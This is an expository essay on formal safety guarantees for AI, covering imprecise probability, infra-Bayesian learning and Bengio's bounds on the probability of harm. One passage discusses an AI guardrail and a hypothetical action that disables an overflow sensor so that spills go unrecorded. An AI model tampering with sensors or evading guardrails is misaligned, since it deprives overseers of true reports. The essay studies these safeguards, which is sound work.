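Dalrymple argued that physics can be trusted because physicists have tested their theories far beyond the conditions in any power station. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has a different view of what such tests establish. In *Where do laws of nature come from?*, the first part of her book *The Dappled World*, she argues that laws describe what she calls nomological machines. A nomological machine is a fixed enough arrangement of parts, with stable enough capacities, that behaves regularly when run repeatedly in a stable enough environment. The law holds only relative to the machine's successful running. Cartwright's examples include the planetary system and an ordinary battery, which she says behave regularly so long as nothing interferes.

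Cartwright holds that capacities are more basic than laws. *Heterogeneity according to Cartwright* (2014) reports her view that laws arise when parts with stable capacities operate repeatedly "in particularly fortunate circumstances". In other circumstances, the parts may still have their capacities, but there may be no law covering what they produce together. In an earlier essay, Cartwright describes planting camellias, which do well in rich soil but badly in hot soil, in manure that was both rich and hot. Some died and some thrived. She could explain each outcome afterwards, but no law let her predict it.

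This view poses a problem for plans to join an epidemic model to a power-grid model. Even if each model works well in its own field, the two together may not predict what happens when a lockdown coincides with a heatwave. The view also weakens the appeal to particle physics, because the Large Hadron Collider is one of the most carefully shielded arrangements ever built, while an electrical substation is exposed to outside interference, such as animals getting into the equipment.

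Hoefer, another philosopher, defends the more common view that there are universal fundamental laws, and he thinks the history and present state of physics give strong and varied evidence for them. He is probably right about the substation, since no one has observed a violation of the conservation of energy when a squirrel gets into one. But Cartwright's argument doesn't require the laws to fail there. In *How the laws of physics still lie*, an interview in The Philosophers' Magazine, she objects to the expectation that very abstract principles already contain descriptions of what happens in the world. Energy is conserved whether or not the squirrel gets in, but a model of the substation has to specify which happens.

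Her view is fairly encouraging for engineers, who build shielded arrangements. Fences, casings and circuit breakers all help make a simple model true, but nobody can shield an economy in this way.

### The Mars lander

In 2024, Andrew Dickson used this tradition to criticize guaranteed safe AI. He started from the claim that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world, and illustrated it with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used a formal tool to show that bugs inside the landing software would not make it fail. Their proof did not cover the physical landing, or even the possibility that a faulty transistor would stop the computer.

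To estimate the remaining risk, Dickson noted that about half of all Mars missions have failed and cited an analysis that attributed about 20% of the risk to software. If that share is right, perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%. The example shows what this proof covered, but it is weaker evidence about the limits of proof in general, because the engineers worked when proofs were expensive and proved what was easiest. Dickson also pointed to self-driving cars, whose makers have strong reason to want a proof that their cars won't crash but have never produced one.

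He then argued that the worst threats from AI are too complicated to model. To show that a DNA sequence is harmless, he thought, scientists would have to simulate its effects on a whole human body over years, and they had barely managed to simulate one very simple cell. A chatbot's answer might end up in a political speech or an email to a stranger, so a modeller who wanted to rule out misinformation wouldn't know whose mind to model.

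Defenders reply that Dickson attacked a broader claim than they had made. Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA machine, for example, needs no model of the human body, which answers his objection to that machine. But he was also responding to Dalrymple and colleagues, who did make the broader claim when they wrote of keeping the risk of harmful applications of a sequence below a bound. Ammann agrees with Dickson about chatbots. She thinks that natural language is too open for this approach, and that the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains better.

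The reply doesn't answer other critics, who complain that advocates talk about narrow, well-understood systems when asked whether the approach is feasible, but about controlling AI in general when asked why it matters. The subtitle of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper does call provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI". Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up to wide protection, especially for critical infrastructure. That is a reasonable hope, but a much smaller claim than the subtitle's.

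### Missing measurements

Dickson also argued that even a perfect model needs a starting point, and that measuring one may be hopeless. Scientists at Google had spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

This is the weakest of his objections, because a bound doesn't need exact initial conditions. The tank proof assumed only that the level starts below 900 litres, and it works equally well for 200 litres or 899. The double pendulum can do with even less. Suppose that nobody recorded its starting position and we know only that somebody released it from rest. At worst both rods pointed straight up, so the upper weight can fall two metres and the lower one four. That releases 6 × 9.81 ≈ 58.9 joules, and neither weight can ever move faster than

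v = √(2 × 58.9) ≈ 10.9 metres a second.

Not knowing the starting position raises the bound from 7.7 to 10.9. This result does not show whether bounds on larger systems stay tight enough to be useful.

In Ammann's biological version, scientists could show that a virus can't infect people without simulating a person. She argues that they could check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and show that no pair lets the virus in. This is more cautious than necessary and would also rule out some useful gene therapies. She admits that the wider defence system she would build on such checks is beyond present abilities. The check also covers only one route to harm, since a bacterium can release a toxin without entering any cell. With such a bound, scientists don't need exact data about a body, but they still have to know the ways a sequence can do damage.

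Dickson made a stronger point when he asked how anyone knows that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. A factory may have made a mistake, or somebody may have added a back door. The tank had this problem, because the building contained a different pump from the one in the proof. Advocates propose hardware that erases its secret keys when someone tampers with it. That would help, but the claim that the sensor detects tampering is again a claim about a physical device, so Dickson seems right that such proofs need continuing inspections.

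### What testing assumes

The most general reply, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. Whether formal models are therefore comparable to other methods in this respect depends on what those methods assume.

Suppose an engineer who distrusts proofs fills the real tank 1,000 times and it never overflows. If each filling has the same probability p of an overflow, independently of the others, the chance of 1,000 fillings without an overflow is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%, so she can be fairly confident that p is no higher. To be as confident that p is at most 1 in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 fillings without an overflow. This assumes that future fillings will be like the ones she tested.

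So she has no unconditional guarantee either, but her assumption fails in different circumstances from the modeller's. Her tests use the real pump, whatever it delivers. If people sometimes leave the hatch open in the rain, some of her fillings may include that, although she never thought of it. The modeller's proof misses both, but it covers every combination of events that the model allows, including ones too rare to turn up in 1,000 fillings. Rare combinations matter especially in software. Paulson compares testing a computer to test-driving a car that runs beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

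The reply therefore shows that no method guarantees anything about the world. It doesn't show that formal models are as reliable as other methods, because one method's assumptions may be much more likely to hold than another's. For a chip or a sorting program, the assumptions behind a proof are probably safer. For a pump of unknown make, a few hundred fillings may be better evidence than a theorem, and for an epidemic neither method is much use by itself.

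Writing assumptions down is useful in itself. Anyone with a flow meter can check "the inflow never exceeds 5 litres a second", today and again next year, whereas an inspector would find little to measure in "the future will be like the tests". A list of assumptions can't include what nobody thought of, such as the moon, and it can make people overconfident. Fetzer had this worry about proofs, and Oreskes and colleagues disliked the word "verified" for the same reason. A label reading "guaranteed not to overflow" would mislead the tank's owner. "Will not overflow if the inflow is at most 5 litres a second" leaves out the other assumptions, but whoever fits the next pump would at least know from it what to check.

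## Representing ignorance by sets of probabilities

The tank's engineer could be cautious about the inflow by assuming a higher limit, but being cautious about a probability is harder. If she knows only that a part rarely fails, she assumes more than she knows when she sets its failure probability at 0.004, and anything she proves from that number rests on the same unsupported assumption. One remedy is to keep every probability that fits the evidence and prove only what holds for all of them. Statisticians and philosophers have worked on this idea for decades under the name "imprecise probability", and a recent theory called infra-Bayesianism uses it to describe how an agent could learn.

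### Credal sets

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. You have watched a hundred tosses of one, and about half came up heads. The other may be biased, and you have never seen it tossed. If your belief about heads has to be one number, symmetry suggests ½ for both coins, which hides the difference in evidence. With sets of probabilities, the first coin gets only the value ½ and the second gets every value from 0 to 1.

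The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set of distributions a credal set. An event's lower probability is the lowest that any distribution in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. The upper probability of rain is therefore 1 minus the lower probability of no rain. Similarly, the lower expectation of a quantity is its lowest expected value under any distribution in the set. When new evidence arrives, each distribution is updated by the usual rule for conditional probability, though this can leave the range of probabilities as wide as before ("inertia") or even widen it ("dilation").

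The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book gave the field its name, interpreted these numbers as prices. Suppose the probability of heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%, and a ticket pays £1 on heads. You would buy the ticket for less than 28p and sell it for more than 70p, but do neither at prices in between. Someone with a single exact probability has no such range, because at any price they would accept at least one side of the bet.

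Many people seem to choose as if they held sets of probabilities. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefer "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both choices, because if r, b and y are the three probabilities, the first requires r > b and the second requires b + y > r + y, so b > r. Both choices do fit if people compare lower probabilities, meaning the lowest probability of winning that any distribution in the set gives each bet. This is ⅓ for red and 0 for blue, and ⅔ for "blue or yellow" and ⅓ for "red or yellow". Some experiments have found this pattern less often, and it may partly reflect a suspicion that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.

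### A part and its backup

A part that is still working fails on any given day with a probability between 0.001 and 0.01. The chance that it fails within 30 days is then between

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3% and 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

The range holds as long as the daily probability stays between the two limits, whether it is fixed but unmeasured or changes with the weather.

A Bayesian would object that uncertainty about the rate can itself have a distribution. That gives a single probability of failure, but it depends on how she describes her ignorance. If she spreads her belief evenly over the daily rate, the chance of failure within 30 days is 15%. The same limits imply an average lifetime of 100 to 1,000 days, and if she spreads her belief evenly over that, the chance is about 7%. The credal set gives 3% to 26% whether the limits are stated as rates or lifetimes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy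 has a similar case from climate science, where one modeller might describe how fast ice falls out of clouds and another how long it stays there. If the Bayesian has good data on similar parts, her answer is better, because it uses that data.

Now add a backup that fails during the same 30 days with a probability of at most 10%. If the two failures are independent, both fail with a probability of at most

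0.26 × 0.10 = 2.6%.

Independence is an extra assumption, and a shared power cable would break it. If nobody knows how the failures are related, all that follows is

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)),

where A and B are the two failures. The upper bound is then 10%, which the system reaches if the main part also fails in every case where the backup does. In that worst case the main part adds no protection at all. Partial knowledge helps. If an engineer can show that the backup fails in at most 20% of the cases where the main part has failed, the bound drops to 0.26 × 0.20 = 5.2%.

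Averaging experts' probabilities can introduce dependence that none of them believes in. Suppose one expert thinks that two parts each fail with probability ⅓, another thinks ⅔, and both are sure that the failures are independent. Averaging their opinions gives a probability of ½ that each part fails and 5/18, or about 28%, that both fail. If the failures were independent, the probability that both fail would be 25%. A set containing the two opinions separately preserves the independence that the experts agree on.

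### Decision rules

With one distribution, the usual advice is to choose the option with the highest expected gain. With a set of distributions, that option may differ from one distribution to another. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for this case.

- The worst-case rule picks the option with the highest lower expectation.
- Maximality discards an option if some other single option has a higher expected gain under every distribution in the set.
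- E-admissibility, which Levi advocated, keeps an option only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set.
- Interval dominance discards an option if its highest expected gain is below the lowest expected gain of another.

His example is the coin whose probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%, with a choice of six bets.

| Bet | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Expected gain | Rules that keep it |
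|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | maximality, E-admissibility, interval dominance |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | maximality, E-admissibility, interval dominance |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | maximality, E-admissibility, interval dominance |
| 4 | 0.50 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | worst case, maximality, interval dominance |
| 6 | 4.10 | −0.30 | 0.93 to 2.78 | interval dominance |

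Bet 5 is the worst-case choice because it always pays 2.35, but it is not E-admissible, because bet 2 has a higher expected gain whenever the probability of heads is below 40%, and bet 3 has a higher expected gain otherwise. Choosing at random between bet 2, with probability 20%, and bet 3, with probability 80%, is also better than bet 5, since the expected gain is 2.40 whatever the probability of heads.

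If the set contains only one distribution, the rules agree. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) points out that maximality and E-admissibility then both reduce to maximizing expected utility. With larger sets, these two rules often allow several options, so choosing one requires a further criterion. The worst-case rule usually picks just one. It also matches the form of a safety guarantee, because "the probability of harm is at most 2.6%" is a statement about the least favourable distribution in the set.

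The worst-case rule can go wrong when choices come one after another. Suppose you are offered two bets on a coin you know nothing about. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each bet alone could have an expected loss of 10, so someone who applies the rule to one bet at a time refuses both, even though taking both wins 5 for certain. The philosopher Adam Elga used a problem like this to argue that rational beliefs must be precise. He later acknowledged that some decision rules for credal sets forbid refusing both. Applying the worst-case rule to whole plans also solves the problem, since "take both" has the best worst case, but only if the agent sticks to its plan as it learns more.

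### What Bayesian guarantees assume

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a weight, and moves weight towards the ones that predict well. Suppose the true hypothesis starts with weight w. The learner's probability for a sequence of observations x is a weighted sum over all the hypotheses, so

learner's probability of x ≥ w × true probability of x.

If w is 1%, the learner never gives a sequence less than a hundredth of its true probability, however long the sequence is. Over thousands of observations, a single factor of a hundred matters little, so the learner's predictions on the whole become nearly as good as the true ones. If the truth is not on the list, w is 0 and the inequality gives no useful bound. The assumption that the truth is on the list is called realizability.

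Without it, a learner can become both confident and wrong. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, that the tank's pump surges on 10% of days or that it surges on 50%, and starts by treating them as equally likely. The pump actually surges on 10% of dry days and on every day of the rainy season. After 100 dry days with 10 surges, the learner favours "10%" by about 10¹⁶ to 1. Once the rainy season starts, each day's surge divides those odds by 5, so the learner takes 23 days to find "50%" more likely, which is also wrong because the pump is now surging every day.

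Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that realizability is often unrealistic for agents in the physical world. Any family of hypotheses that included an exact description of physical law would be too large to work with, because the world is computationally far more complex than the agent. They also find limits in the usual ways of relaxing the assumption. One way is to let the guarantee weaken as the distance between the world and the nearest model grows. This typically requires the model to be roughly right everywhere, but real approximations often fail in particular regions, as the tank model may when somebody opens the hatch.

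### Hypotheses about part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to avoid assuming realizability. In this theory, a single hypothesis can be a credal set, which fixes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. Uncertainty about the rest is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, meaning that nobody has grounds for assigning probabilities to it. The programme Dalrymple founded now funds a related project of Kosoy's.

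*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates this with a small city. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and the road to each crosses a third road with its own traffic. The hypothesis specifies the average total number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road, but not how the leisure trips divide between beach and cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films or the traffic lights.

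That is enough to choose the lights without predicting where people will go. If a light is red for R seconds in every 60, a driver waits R²/120 seconds on average. Suppose the beach road has 20 seconds of red and the cinema road has 40. Leisure drivers then wait 3.3 seconds on average if they all go to the beach and 13.3 if they all go to the cinema. With 30 seconds of red on each road, they wait 7.5 seconds on average wherever they go. Drivers on the third road, who have red whenever the leisure drivers have green, also wait less with equal red times, averaging 15 seconds in total at the two junctions instead of 16.7. Equal red times therefore have the better worst case.

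In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts the doses of several drugs every month for a patient with three symptoms. Studies give formulas for two of the symptoms, with unknown parameters that vary between patients. The third depends on the patient's history in a way nobody understands, so the hypothesis leaves it unspecified. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis would have to assign probabilities to that symptom as well.

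### Updating without abandoning the plan

Ellsberg's urn shows why updating is difficult under the worst-case rule. Someone draws a marble and tells you whether it is yellow. You win if it is, and otherwise you have to bet on red or blue. The share of blue marbles, s, lies between 0 and ⅔, and the share of yellow ones is ⅔ − s.

Before the draw, the plan "bet on red if it isn't yellow" wins with probability ⅓ + (⅔ − s) = 1 − s, which could be as low as ⅓. The plan "bet on blue" wins with probability s + (⅔ − s) = ⅔, whatever s is, so you plan to bet on blue.

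You then hear that the marble isn't yellow. If every distribution in the set updates in the usual way, the probability of red becomes ⅓ ÷ (⅓ + s), which is at least ⅓. The probability of blue becomes s ÷ (⅓ + s), which could be 0. Under the worst-case rule, you now bet on red, abandoning your plan even though it already allowed for this news.

Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by attaching a weight and an offset to each distribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a version for finite problems. A distribution μ with weight λ and offset b values a return f at

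λ × E[f] + b,

where E[f] is the average of f under μ. The lower expectation is the smallest such value in the set. After an observation, the agent

- restricts each distribution to the cases that fit the observation, without rescaling it;
- adds to the offset the return expected from the cases now ruled out, each counted with its probability;
- rescales the whole set so that a return of 0 in every case has lower expectation 0, and a return of 1 has lower expectation 1.

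In the urn, the observation rules out yellow, which would have won you 1, so each distribution gets an offset of ⅔ − s. Betting on red is now worth ⅓ + (⅔ − s), with a minimum of ⅓, and betting on blue is worth s + (⅔ − s) = ⅔. (The last step changes nothing here.) These values are the same as before the draw, so you keep to the plan. The worst urn for a bet on blue has no blue marbles, but it also has the most yellow ones, and the offset adds back the value of the yellow draws that would have won.

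Your choice then depends on what you would have won in a case that you know did not happen. Someone who ignores that case after the draw loses the ⅔ guarantee that the plan had at the start, though taking it into account may look strange by then. If the set contains only one distribution, the offset is the same for every option and drops out, which leaves ordinary Bayesian updating.

### Kosoy's regret bounds

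A decision rule is of limited use if the agent can never learn which hypothesis is right. Kosoy studied such learning for bandits, a standard model of repeated choice named after slot machines. In each round the agent picks an action, called an arm, and receives a reward that depends on the arm and the outcome. In her version, a hypothesis H assigns a credal set H(x) to each arm x. When the agent picks x, the environment may draw the outcome from any distribution in H(x), and that distribution may depend on everything that has happened so far.

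The agent can't hope to do as well as someone who knows what the environment will do. Kosoy therefore compares it with the best reward that someone who knew H could guarantee:

V = max over arms x of (min over distributions in H(x) of the expected reward).

The regret after N rounds is N × V minus the lowest expected total reward that the agent could get if the environment obeys H. She proved that for her algorithm, regret grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√N, and 100 times as many rounds cut it to about a tenth. If wrong hypotheses are always a clear distance from the truth, in a sense she makes precise, regret grows only as fast as log N.

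The result has conditions.

- In every round, the environment behaves as one of the hypotheses allows.
- Each hypothesis restricts only the average outcome, and does so with linear equations.
- A fixed number of parameters describes all the hypotheses, again in a linear way.
- Small changes in the outcome cause only small changes in the reward, and the reward for an average outcome is never more than the average of the rewards.

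The requirement of equations allows "beach trips and cinema trips add up to 0.6 on average" but excludes "the part fails with probability between 0.001 and 0.01", which is a pair of inequalities. An engineer who already knows that range can still act on it. The difficulty arises when an agent has to learn which of many inequalities holds. Kosoy gives a family of cases with D dimensions that turn into inequalities in the limit, where regret grows at least as fast as N to the power (D − 3)/(D − 1). With 21 dimensions that is N⁰·⁹, so the agent barely improves.

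Her algorithm is also less cautious than the phrase "worst case" suggests. It keeps a list of the hypotheses that are still plausible and acts on the one with the highest guaranteed reward. It therefore assumes the worst about whatever each hypothesis leaves open, but assumes that the most favorable hypothesis is true. This optimism makes it learn quickly, because actions that yield less than expected help rule out hypotheses. The method suits traffic lights, where a bad day means some extra waiting. It would be a poor way to find out which valve settings burst a pipe, and a bandit model can't represent a pipe that stays burst.

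Appel and Kosoy have since extended the theory to a much wider range of hypotheses and worked out which families of hypotheses an agent can learn at a rate like √N or another power of N below 1. In the linear case, their bound grows in proportion to the dimension of the family of models, whereas the 2024 bound grew with the square of the dimension. They also cover tasks with several steps that restart after each attempt. Neither paper offers an algorithm known to be efficient. Kosoy's 2024 analysis leaves out computational complexity, and Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm for tasks with several steps is not efficient.

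### A first implementation

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues reported the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. They tested it without Knightian uncertainty on four simple bandit problems, and its results exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent.

They then gave it two arms, each with a reward of 1 or 0. The first gives 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly hostile process picks new probabilities in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, and it averages 0.3 less per round than it would with the first arm. An agent that always pulls the first arm can average 0.5 less than it would with the second, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8.

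The infra-Bayesian agent had the lower worst-case regret, but the comparison is weak because the Bayesian agents in this test were certain from the start of one particular pair of probabilities, at a corner of the allowed range. As Aryal and colleagues say, a Bayesian who spread belief evenly over the range would also pull the second arm. The test shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the stated ranges don't supply, but not that a sensible Bayesian would do worse.

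The agent also does not learn in this test. Even if the first arm gives higher rewards for a thousand rounds, the agent stays with the second, because a hostile process could be producing those rewards to make it switch. Staying is right if there is such a process. If the first arm always gives 0.7 and the second 0.4, the agent loses 0.3 a round forever. By Kosoy's measure it still has no regret, because it always gets the guaranteed 0.4.

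In a further test, the agents had more to learn, because they didn't know which of two arms gave a reward 70% of the time and which 30%. In "risky" worlds, the arm that gave rewards more often also occasionally caused a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4%, the same as a Bayesian who expected 99%. A Bayesian whose prior was badly wrong, expecting only 1% of worlds to be risky, had a rate of 65%. But when 1% of worlds really were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had much higher regret than the Bayesian with the correct prior, with a median of 39.6 against 0.4.

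All these problems are tiny, with a finite number of outcomes and a small set of hypotheses. In a few of them, such as a puzzle about a predictor, the environment responds to the agent's policy. But the problems have no state, so nothing the agent does in one round changes what it can do in the next. A power grid has a state, since a line that trips now changes the flows a second later. Aryal and colleagues list multi-step decisions as future work.

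### A weaker form of realizability

Infra-Bayesianism replaces realizability with the weaker assumption that at least one hypothesis is true. Appel and Kosoy call a hypothesis true if, after every possible history and for every action, the real distribution of outcomes lies in the set that the hypothesis allows. No hypothesis has to describe the world exactly, so the traffic hypothesis can be true even though nobody could list the reasons why people go to the beach.

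Several hypotheses can be true at once. If a pump delivers 8 litres a second, the hypotheses "at most 12" and "at most 20" are both true. An agent with low regret against every hypothesis gets, on average, nearly the highest reward that any true hypothesis guarantees. The agent can therefore keep a vague hypothesis as a fallback without losing the guarantee from a more precise one, although learning may take longer with more hypotheses.

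The agent could even add the hypothesis that anything can happen. This is certain to be true, at least for the outcomes that the model has names for, but it guarantees nothing better than the worst of them. The hypothesis that at most 12 litres a second enter the tank, from any source, would let an engineer prove that the tank won't overflow if the valve starts to close early enough, but rain through the open hatch can make that hypothesis false. The hypothesis that at most 12 litres a second enter through the valve, and that other sources may add any amount, remains true when it rains, but it is too weak to prove that the tank won't overflow. It is hard to find a hypothesis that is both true and informative enough to be useful.

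A credal set that excludes the true distribution misleads in the same way as a single wrong number. Suppose a heatwave raises the part's daily chance of failure to 0.02 for a month. The chance that the part fails within those 30 days is then about 45%, but every distribution in the engineer's set gives 26% or less.

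## Weighing many theories and bounding the probability of harm

A credal set doesn't weight the distributions in it, so under the worst-case rule a far-fetched one can decide the outcome as easily as a well-supported one. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award and worked with Dalrymple on the guaranteed safe AI proposal, wants the evidence to count for more. In his approach, an AI keeps many theories of the world and weighs each by how well it has predicted the data. The AI then rejects an action if a sufficiently plausible theory predicts harm. Bengio argues in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that it would be too dangerous for a superintelligent AI to be confidently wrong about the harm its actions could do.

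### A committee with one right member

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) begins with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory of the world. The theories all fit the available data equally well, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. When someone proposes an action, each member estimates the probability that it will do harm.

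Suppose nine of ten members put that probability at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 50%. The average is about 5%. If the tenth member has the right theory, the average understates the danger tenfold. The highest estimate can't understate it, because one member is right and nobody's estimate is higher.

A realistic collection of theories includes absurd ones, and for any action, some absurd theory will predict disaster. The paper therefore weighs each theory by its posterior probability, which is its prior probability times the probability of the data under that theory, rescaled so that the total over all theories is 1. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a prior that favours simple theories, for instance by giving more weight to those with short descriptions.

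### The harm bound

Bounding the probability of harm is easier when the data are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. If the true theory has a prior above zero and no two theories are identical, the posterior eventually converges on the true theory. From some point on, the theory with the highest value of posterior × predicted probability of harm will not underestimate that probability. But the theorem doesn't specify when that point comes, and an agent whose actions affect what it sees next doesn't receive independent data.

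The paper's main result drops independence. Write w for the prior of the true theory and δ for the chance of failure that the user will accept. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ the largest value, over all theories, of (posterior × predicted harm) ÷ (δ × w).

A bounded-confidence world model gives an upper bound on the probability of harm, along with the probability that this bound holds.

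The proof relies on the fact that a Bayesian's probability for a true theory seldom falls far below its prior. For example, two theories about a fair coin might each have a prior of ½. The true theory gives heads a probability of 50%, and its rival gives heads 80%. After one toss, the posterior of the true theory is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.8) = 5/13 if the coin lands heads and 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2) = 5/7 if it lands tails. The reciprocals of these posteriors are 2.6 and 1.4. Since heads and tails are equally likely, the reciprocal averages 2, the same as before the toss.

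The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior never rises on average, whatever the rival theories are. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share on which nobody can expect a profit. Such a share has at most one chance in ten of ever rising tenfold, because otherwise people could profit on average by buying it and selling once it did. By the same reasoning, known as Ville's inequality, the chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ × w is at most δ.

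The rest is a line of algebra. As long as the true theory's posterior is at least δ × w,

true harm = (its posterior × true harm) ÷ its posterior ≤ (its posterior × true harm) ÷ (δ × w).

Nobody knows which theory is the true one, but the maximum over all theories includes it.

### Working with the bound

Let δ be 0.1 and w be 0.001, so that δ × w = 10⁻⁴. Suppose harm has a probability of 1 under a theory with a posterior of 10⁻⁶. That theory contributes 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 1%, and if no other theory contributes more, the bound is 1%. If the theory's posterior is instead 10⁻⁴, the bound is 1, which is vacuous, meaning true but too loose to guide a decision.

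The bound can be too high even without alarming outsiders. Suppose the true theory has nearly all the posterior probability and gives an action a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. The formula again gives a bound of 1, although the action is fairly safe and the evidence for that is excellent. For a bound of 1%, a theory this dominant would have to put the chance of harm at one in a million or less. Someone also has to choose w without knowing which theory is true, and the guarantee no longer holds if w is too high.

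Bengio and colleagues call this the "weak" bound and prove a better one that uses a shortlist of theories. They rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the sum of its own posterior and those of all theories ranked above it. If α is below δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays on the shortlist. While it does, the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory on the shortlist.

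With α just below 10⁻⁴, the alarming theory with a posterior of 10⁻⁶ drops off the shortlist. The bound then falls from 1 to the dominant theory's 1 in 10,000, provided no other theory on the list gives a higher probability of harm. If the alarming theory had a posterior of 0.001, it would be on the list and the bound would stay at 1, so a theory with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true can still block an action. Finding the shortlist is also much harder computationally than estimating the posterior.

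Keeping several theories helps when data can't decide between them. Suppose an AI learns about overflows from a sensor on the tank's rim. In one theory, harm means that water spills, and in another, that the sensor records a spill. As long as the sensor works, both theories predict the same data, so their relative odds stay the same. They differ on an action that disables the sensor. With a small enough α, both stay on the shortlist, and if tampering also counts as harm in the theory about real spills, the AI rejects the action. This works only before the first tampering, because records from a broken sensor would favour the theory about records.

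### The exploding bandit

The paper tests these rules on a bandit with ten arms. Each arm has a known list of ten 0s and 1s, and one hidden list of the same kind determines the rewards. An arm's average reward is the number of places where its list and the hidden list both have a 1, and each pull adds random noise. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and all of them start out equally likely.

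If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so the arms with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. The agent makes up to 25 pulls and tends to choose arms with high expected rewards. Before each pull, a guardrail blocks every arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a limit. If it blocks them all, the episode ends.

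Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with each of several guardrails.

- A guardrail that knew the hidden list allowed almost no explosions at strict limits. At a limit of 10% it allowed many, because a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls adds up to about 93%.
- A guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions, weighted by posterior, allowed no explosions at strict limits and many at looser ones. At the looser limits, the agent generally earned less than with the guardrail that knew the list.
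- The shortlist guardrail blocked almost everything when α was close to 0, so the agent rarely exploded and earned little. With α close to 1 it blocked very little, and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as averaging, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.
- A guardrail using the rule for independent data, whose assumptions fail here, was about as cautious as the shortlist with a small α.

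Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 90% guarantee requires α to be below about 10⁻⁴, where the guardrail blocks nearly everything. For larger α, the shortlist's estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem promises, but this good overall record came from the less dangerous arms. When an arm's true chance of exploding was 50%, the estimate was usually too low.

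These results support the theorem but give little reason to prefer the shortlist to a plain average. The experiment also did not test realizability, because the hidden list was always one of the 1,024 theories.

### When the true theory is missing

If the true theory is not among those considered, w is 0 and the bound does not apply. The engineer doesn't know that it is missing, so she will calculate with whatever prior she thinks the true theory has.

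*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) establishes what the posterior does in this case. With independent data and under some technical conditions, it concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over what really happens, of

ln(true probability ÷ the theory's probability).

Because this is an average, common events can count for much more than rare ones. Suppose an engineer fills a tank once a day and notes whether the flow meter reads high and whether the tank overflows. These events are independent, and she has two theories.

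| | Meter reads high | Tank overflows |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 50% of days | 1 day in 1,000 |
| Theory A | 50% of days | 1 day in 1,000,000 |
| Theory B | 60% of days | 1 day in 1,000 |

Theory A is closer to reality than theory B, with a divergence of about 0.006 compared with about 0.020, even though A greatly underestimates the probability of overflows and B gets it right. A is also right about the meter, while B is slightly wrong about it.

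Suppose that in 1,000 days the meter reads high 500 times and the tank overflows once. The overflow multiplies the odds in favour of B by 1,000. The meter readings multiply the odds in favour of A by (0.25 ÷ 0.24)⁵⁰⁰, or about 700 million, and the 999 days without an overflow add a factor of 2.7. If the engineer started with even odds, she now favours A by about 2 million to 1, even though she has seen an overflow, which under A has a one-in-a-million chance per day.

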